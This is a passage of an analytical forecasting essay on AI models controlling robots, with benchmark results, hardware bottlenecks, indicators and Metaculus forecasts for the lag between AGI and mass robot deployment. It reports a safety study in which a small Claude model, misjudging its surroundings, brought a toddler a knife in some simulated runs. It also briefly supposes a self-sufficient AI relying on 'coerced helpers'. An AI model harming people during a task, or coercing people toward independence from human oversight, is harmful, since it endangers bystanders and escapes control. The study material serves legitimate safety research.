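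OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in only 31 of 70 episodes across the other seven tasks. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. These models can find checkmate and add large numbers, so their trouble with dishes and clothes is close to what Moravec's paradox predicts.

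*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares the earlier GPT-6 Astra's performance on simulated and real robots. In simulation, the researchers gave the model recorded demonstrations of each task and up to ten times the usual number of steps. It solved nearly every task on several standard tests and 82% of those on RoboDojo, a harder test, where the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate.

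Neither advantage carried over to real machines. The researchers had the model control eight kinds of robot without demonstrations, usually for up to an hour per trial, while a person held an emergency stop.

| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with a single arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

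These samples are small, but if the model could insert a plug one time in four, it would fail 11 times in a row only about 4% of the time. CATL's humanoids reportedly do a similar job with 99% reliability, presumably because engineers prepared them for particular connectors in a particular factory, while GPT-6 Astra had only general knowledge and instructions.

Repeated attempts also strained real hardware. Finger joints stalled under load and reached 62 °C. An overheated torso ended both trials of a flower-collecting task. Plugs pressed in at a bad angle triggered faults that the model couldn't clear. An AI that learns by trial and error will need sturdier robots, because present ones often can't withstand the errors.

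The slowness should be easier to fix. On the humanoid, one attempt to pick up an object and drop it elsewhere took over an hour, but the model spent about 90% of that time thinking. With instant thinking, the attempt would still take about six minutes, far longer than a person needs. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that researchers disagree about whether one large model could run a robot alone. One thought a single large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Another expected robots to still need a small model on board in case the internet connection fails.

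Combining a general AI model with a specialised robot model already works better than using either alone. In one RoboDojo comparison, the specialised model π0.5 succeeded 7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 16%. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed the movements that π0.5 proposed, four at a time, success rose to 26%. Adding notes from demonstrations raised it to 54%, with about seven times as much computing. Similarly, in Anthropic's own tests, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already handle the movement.

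### Trouble with seeing

Many of the remaining errors start with perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

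The test includes only questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary use. The share of visual errors also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. But other tests support the finding. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that, before GPT-6 Astra was added, eight models all failed 16% of the items in each of three runs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something the picture didn't show directly. On questions about whether a person could use or reach an object, the usual mistake was misjudging size and fit, which a robot has to judge every time it puts something away.

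A robot also has to keep reassessing the scene as it changes. In the GPT-6 Astra study, the model concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle and peg overlapped in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. On a real two-armed robot, however, the model moved its free arm until that wrist's camera showed the mouth of a vase, then put the flower in. Human operators rarely move an arm to get a better view because they can see the scene directly, so a robot trained on their recordings would have few examples to learn from.

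Perception errors can make a well-behaved model dangerous. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved safely in text. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so real rates should be lower, but a care home would be unlikely to accept a robot based on its written answers alone.

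These weaknesses should matter less after AGI, because a system that kept misjudging size and fit couldn't do remote work such as flying drones. Some of the present gap in robot skill therefore exists because today's AI falls short of AGI, and that part would close before the lag began.

### Do smarter models make better controllers?

The short-lag view needs AI models' progress in other skills to carry over to robot control, and so far it mostly does. The evaluation company Playground combines many robot tests into one index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models' positions on the index with their results on 13 coding benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.81, meaning that models that write better code usually control robots better too.

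Progress has also been very fast. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on real two-armed robots, with 30 trials of each of 16 tasks. The model succeeded in 41.2% of trials, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It spread out a crumpled T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

But general intelligence doesn't explain all of the improvement. On Playground's index, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same test. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above what its coding results predict. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at coding than its predecessor but gained only 70 points with robots. Playground suspects that some developers now train their models specifically for robot use, though its data can't confirm this. If so, AGI won't automatically be good at using robots,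 but developers may not need years of extra work to make it so.

In October, four general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space in a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, but all four lost to one specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognised a pot but grasped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly with both hands once someone told it to use the handles. Better general knowledge should fix mistakes like that, but it won't do much for tasks that depend on touch, such as inserting a plug by feel.

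Speed relative to people offers a crude common scale for mental and physical work. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed a set of tasks with a robot dog about 20 times faster than the fastest team of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts. Much of the work was connecting to the robot and programming it, which an older model had been unable to do alone less than a year before. If robots take 3 to 10 times as long as people at physical tasks, AI's speed relative to people is some 60 to 200 times higher at programming a robot than a robot's is at manual work. This ratio mixes different tasks and different people, and it can't be converted into years. But it suggests that AI could soon do much of the software work in robotics, including producing the simulations and training data that Williams expects roboticists to get from it.

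Playground's projections come closer to giving a time. The best general model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot test. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. If the pace since September continues, the model will complete nine in ten within a year, for about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete only about a quarter by then, which would triple its odds of success from 1:9 to 1:3. If the odds kept tripling every year, it would reach nine in ten after four years, near the end of 2030.

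The faster projection rests on less than three months of data and depends heavily on two models released eight days apart. Extrapolation also has a poor record in robotics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite an analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 expected every household to have a robot by 2020. But those forecasters had no general model that could operate an unfamiliar robot arm. Even under the slower projection, robots would do most of these tasks within a few years, whether or not AGI arrives.

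If either pace is right, teaching robots basic skills should therefore account for little of a ten-year lag. More of it would have to come from achieving the last few per cent of reliability, which took Waymo many years, or from hardware, factories and adoption. A 90 per cent success rate is good on a test, but warehouses already expect more than 99 per cent from robots that only move boxes.

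## Observations that would separate the two views by 2030

In their debate, Cotra and Lee described what they would watch over the next two or three years to see whether self-sufficient AI was on course to arrive within ten years. Lee would follow the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. If the number rose sharply, he would take that as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands and the production of humanoids. She would also push her forecast back if general-purpose robot control stopped improving.

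If robot hands are still poor, Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If someone could, the remaining problem would be price, which should fall as production grows. If no one could at any price, the delay would come from research, and Brooks's prediction that hands will remain poor beyond 2036 would look more likely.

Some of these signs already favour a short lag. OpenAI's latest model more than doubled its predecessor's success rate on real two-armed robots in two months. Koetsier reports that the research firm IDC counted 432% more humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, which, taken literally, is the takeoff Lee described. But most buyers still want humanoids for research, performances or data collection, so shipments are a poor measure of how much work the robots do.

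### Humanoids or machines of any kind

Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine" because a good one could take over a whole job, while a specialised machine usually leaves something for a person to do. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. If humanoids replaced more and more workers outright, he could imagine them doing all the work after another decade or so. Cotra would accept as evidence any machine, humanoid or not, that took over work in chip factories, power stations or mines.

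Lee's signal is useful for judging self-sufficiency, for which the last 1% of a job is crucial. Cotra's is better for judging mass deployment, because 100 million wheeled robots and fixed arms would count too if they did most of a worker's job. Factories might also have little use for even very capable humanoids. Rivière and Denain describe a view that manufacturers have already divided their work between specialised machines and people who mainly think, which leaves few tasks that need better robot hands. The opposing view is that cheaper, more general robots could help small companies that can't justify a custom assembly line.

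Cotra would like someone to map everything that sustains an AI population of millions and count the people it still needs. She guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today. She would track how fast it shrinks, because once it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a few willing or coerced helpers.

Such a map would be hard to draw. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, found it difficult to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Total employment in the supply chain could also be misleading. If chip output quadrupled while the labour behind each chip halved, employment would double even though the supply chain had become much more automated. The hours of human work behind each chip would be a better measure.

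### Eight indicators

Measuring how often a person has to help a robot would help test Lee's worry about upkeep. If each intervention takes five minutes and a robot needs *r* of them an hour, one person can look after at most 12/*r* robots. At one intervention an hour, 100 million working robots would keep about 8 million people busy at any moment. At one per eight-hour shift, they would keep about 1 million busy. For comparison, Waymo's remote staff help each car a little less than once a day. AGI could give remote advice itself, so interventions that need a person on the spot matter most for the lag.

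Upkeep also includes repairing breakdowns. Lee's robot with the weak elbow motor lasts a week of continuous work (168 hours). At $2,000 per repair, that adds about $12 an hour to the running cost, compared with $1 if the robot lasts 2,000 hours. He notes that an AI could tolerate weekly breakdowns if it needed only a thousand bodies. A hundred million such robots would need 14 million repairs a day.

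The table shows what a forecaster might expect by about 2029 under each view. Cotra and Lee gave no thresholds. The ones here are illustrative, and no forecaster has published them. The long-lag figure for reducers is interpolated from the baseline growth that Denain and Rivière expect.

| Indicator | Latest value | Short-lag view, about 2029 | Long-lag view, about 2029 | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
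| Success on untrained tasks in unfamiliar places | No standard measure; 41% in one test of a general model on real robots | Over 90% | Under 60% | XDOF's robot trials |
| Human interventions per robot-hour | None in a 24-hour run of one task | Under 0.1 across many jobs | Over 1 outside prepared sites | DYNA Robotics; other operators' records |
| Running time between failures | No reliable figure for humanoids | Over 2,000 hours | Under 500 hours | Makers' repair records |
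| Humanoids bought for productive work | Probably a minority of the 22,000 to 40,000 shipped in half a year | Over 500,000 a year | Under 100,000 a year | Counterpoint and IDC, if they separate buyers by use |
| Planetary reducers | About 3 million a year | Over 15 million a year | About 8 million a year | Denain and Rivière |
| Gains in robot control from stronger general models | Odds of success nearly tripled in two months | Odds at least triple each year, even on tasks that rely on touch | Slower gains, or gains only after training for particular robots | XDOF; Playground |
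| Connecting the cables inside a PC | No robot had tried the full task by February 2026 | Reliable with unfamiliar PCs | Only in prepared settings | Rivière and Denain |
| Human work behind each AI chip | Unknown | Down by half | Down by less than a quarter | Nobody collects this yet |

The two upkeep indicators would be among the most useful, but companies have little reason to publish bad results. Rental prices might be a substitute. Rivière and Denain mention that suppliers could rent out robots and handle the repairs themselves. A supplier that did so would lose money on fragile machines, so a low hourly price that lasted for years would suggest that its robots rarely broke down, unless investors were covering the losses.

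### The Epoch AI and Metaculus questions

In April 2026, Epoch AI and Metaculus released a series of forecasting questions on robotics that appears to include the questions below. The forecasts are those shown on Metaculus on 5 December.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will robots first put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
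| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25.1% | 53 |
| Will any military deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| What is the most drone deliveries anyone will make in a year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
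| How many robotics companies will reach a value of $100 billion before 2032? | 4.49 | 15 |

The question of when robots will build a house comes closest to separating the two views, because a building site keeps changing and the work requires many skills. A robot-built house in 2029 would greatly surprise people who expect a long lag. If there still isn't one in 2030, that would mean little, since the forecasters don't expect one until 2032.

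The question about Chinese reducers concerns market share, but total reducer output is what limits how many robots the world can build. Chinese makers could hold two-thirds of the market whether that output is small or huge, so their share would not separate the two views.

The military questions can help measure robot production but not manual dexterity. Five thousand four-legged robots would be about 6% of 2025 factory output. Metaculus's forecast for that number rose from 40% in June to 50% in December, but an army could reach it with machines that only walk and carry cameras. Ukraine deployed about 15,000 ground vehicles in 2025, and forecasters cite an expected 30,000 for 2026. Annual doubling would bring that to 480,000 in 2030, so reaching a million would require unusually fast growth. Many of these vehicles could still have human operators.

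Another question is when commercial robots will be able to build a personal computer on their own. In June, 19 forecasters on Metaculus put the date at 13 August 2030. Building one would be a good test of a robot's hands, since the robot has to fit several parts together with millimetre precision. But standard parts make the job easier, and a robot that can assemble a PC may still be unable to repair a machine it has never seen.

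An older question about cooking has a stricter standard for unfamiliar places. The robot must make at least 20 non-trivial dishes across three kitchens that it never saw in training, and fail no more than 1% of the time, according to Mantic's copy of the criteria. As of July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave this a 26% chance before 2030. A robot could still pass this test by luck, since one that fails 3% of the time has a 54% chance of making 20 dishes in a row without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, it would have to make about 300 in a row without a failure.

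The cooking question had 302 forecasters, and the other questions had between 11 and 85. Estimates from groups that small can change a lot when a few people join, so a shift that lasts for months is more informative than one week's estimate.

### How far an observation should move a reader

An observation helps to separate the two views only if one view makes it more likely than the other. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

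odds after = odds before × (chance on the short-lag view ÷ chance on the long-lag view)

Suppose humanoids have a 70% chance of reaching 2,000 hours between failures by 2029 on the short-lag view, and a 20% chance on the long-lag view. If they reach it, the odds of a short lag rise by a factor of 3.5 (0.7 ÷ 0.2). A reader who thought the two views equally likely would then give the short lag a 78% probability, while one who started at 20% would move to 47%.

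If the robots fell short of 2,000 hours, the multiplier would be 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375, and the first reader's probability would drop to 27%. Forecasters should write down both percentages beforehand, because otherwise they may count a success as evidence and ignore a failure.

A change in odds by a factor of 3.5 is large but not extraordinary. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026 the forecast was 74%, so the odds had risen by a factor of 3.5 in nine months. But the forecast was only about whether such a cheap robot would be on sale, and a short lag would require much more. Some robots already cost less than $20,000. Rivière and Denain think a robot at about that price would find a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90%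 reliability.

The factors for several observations can't simply be multiplied together. Three factors of 3.5 would give about 43, but durable robots also tend to sell better, so good repair records and high sales are partly the same evidence. Suppose that once robots are known to last 2,000 hours, productive sales of 500,000 a year have a 90% chance on the short-lag view and a 70% chance on the long-lag view. The sales then multiply the durability factor of 3.5 by only 1.3, for a total of about 4.5.

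The lag could also fall between five and ten years, which neither view covers. If a reader considers short, middle and long lags equally likely, and the observation has a 45% chance of occurring under a middle lag, then seeing it raises the probability of a short lag from 33% to 52%, leaves the middle at 33%, and lowers the probability of a long lag to 15%.

### Striking events that would settle little

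A polished demonstration barely changes the odds because both views predict it. If it has a 95% chance on the short-lag view and 85% on the long-lag view, seeing it multiplies the odds in favor of the short-lag view by only 1.1. Most robot videos are short and heavily edited. Figure released a better one, an uncut hour of a humanoid sorting parcels with a claimed 95% accuracy. But Rivière and Denain note that it worked at about a quarter of an average person's speed, and that Figure didn't show it handling other types or sizes of parcel.

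Benjie Holson's household challenges were a harder test. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American. This is evidence against the view that such skills are beyond present hardware. It is much weaker evidence that robots can perform them reliably, since the robots succeeded only about half the time.

Humanoid robot sales can rise for reasons unrelated to useful work. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026). Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). If research laboratories bought most of these robots, the higher sales would bring parts makers more orders but wouldn't show that a robot's work is worth what it costs.

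Descriptions of the same sales differ too. According to Tao and Zhang, the Chinese industry report that counted 40,000 humanoids claims that the sector has moved beyond small trials into routine use. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes manufacturers putting robots to work on trial factory lines. Repeat orders would help settle the matter, because a company that buys a thousand more robots after finishing a trial probably found them worth the money. Tesla's use of its own Optimus robots in its factories is weaker evidence, since Tesla has other reasons to put them there.

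Even household robots could sell in large numbers before they are reliable. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected that people would have bought 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks by the end of 2030. A different group on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until August 2032, with a range from 2029 to 2038.

A $500 billion manufacturing project would be more significant, because the money could pay for factories and reducers before demand arrived. But at $100,000 per robot, $500 billion would buy 5 million robots, a twentieth of the lower threshold for mass deployment. The forecasters' 80% probability also covers only the launch of such a project, and the money announced may not all be spent.

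### Evidence before AGI exists

None of these observations can measure the lag before AGI exists by the forecaster's own definition. If robots are still poor in 2029 and AGI hasn't arrived, the short-lag view could still be right, because its supporters expect AGI itself to solve many of the problems. Excellent robots wouldn't confirm that view either. If a robot could run a household in 2030, which is Levine's median forecast, and AGI arrived in 2040, the lag might be short only because capable robots had already existed for ten years.

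Before AGI, the evidence is about the separate stages of skill, hardware, factories and adoption. The most relevant observations are those that should still hold after AGI arrives. If general models keep getting better at controlling robots as they get stronger, without special training, that pattern will probably continue with AGI. AGI may not shorten the waits for testing and approval much if a new joint still needs a year of endurance testing in 2029, or a regulator still requires two years of safety records. A shortage of programmers at a robot company is much less relevant, because AGI would end it.

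Forecasters also need to decide in advance which definition of AGI marks the start of the lag, because anyone who chose one after seeing the robots could make the lag look short or long. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI on 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. A system might meet that definition years before AI can do all remote work. The platform's stronger definition includes robotic abilities, as Longterm Wiki's copy shows, so using it would start the measurement after some of the lag had already passed.

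Once AGI does exist, the number of capable robots becomes a direct test. If that number grows *g*-fold each year and has to reach 100 million five years after AGI, then two years after AGI it must already be

100 million ÷ *g*³.

A five-year lag would require a starting stock of 12.5 million robots if the number doubles each year, or 3.7 million if it triples. It would require about 600,000 at 5.5-fold annual growth, the fastest rate that Denain and Rivière derive from wartime production. With fewer than 600,000 robots, a five-year lag would require faster growth than any of their precedents suggests.

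If AGI arrived at the end of 2028, this test would be possible at the end of 2030. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range for that date, factories would be making 1.5 million humanoids a year, and perhaps a million would be in use. The number in use would then have to grow more than fourfold every year to reach 100 million by the end of 2033.
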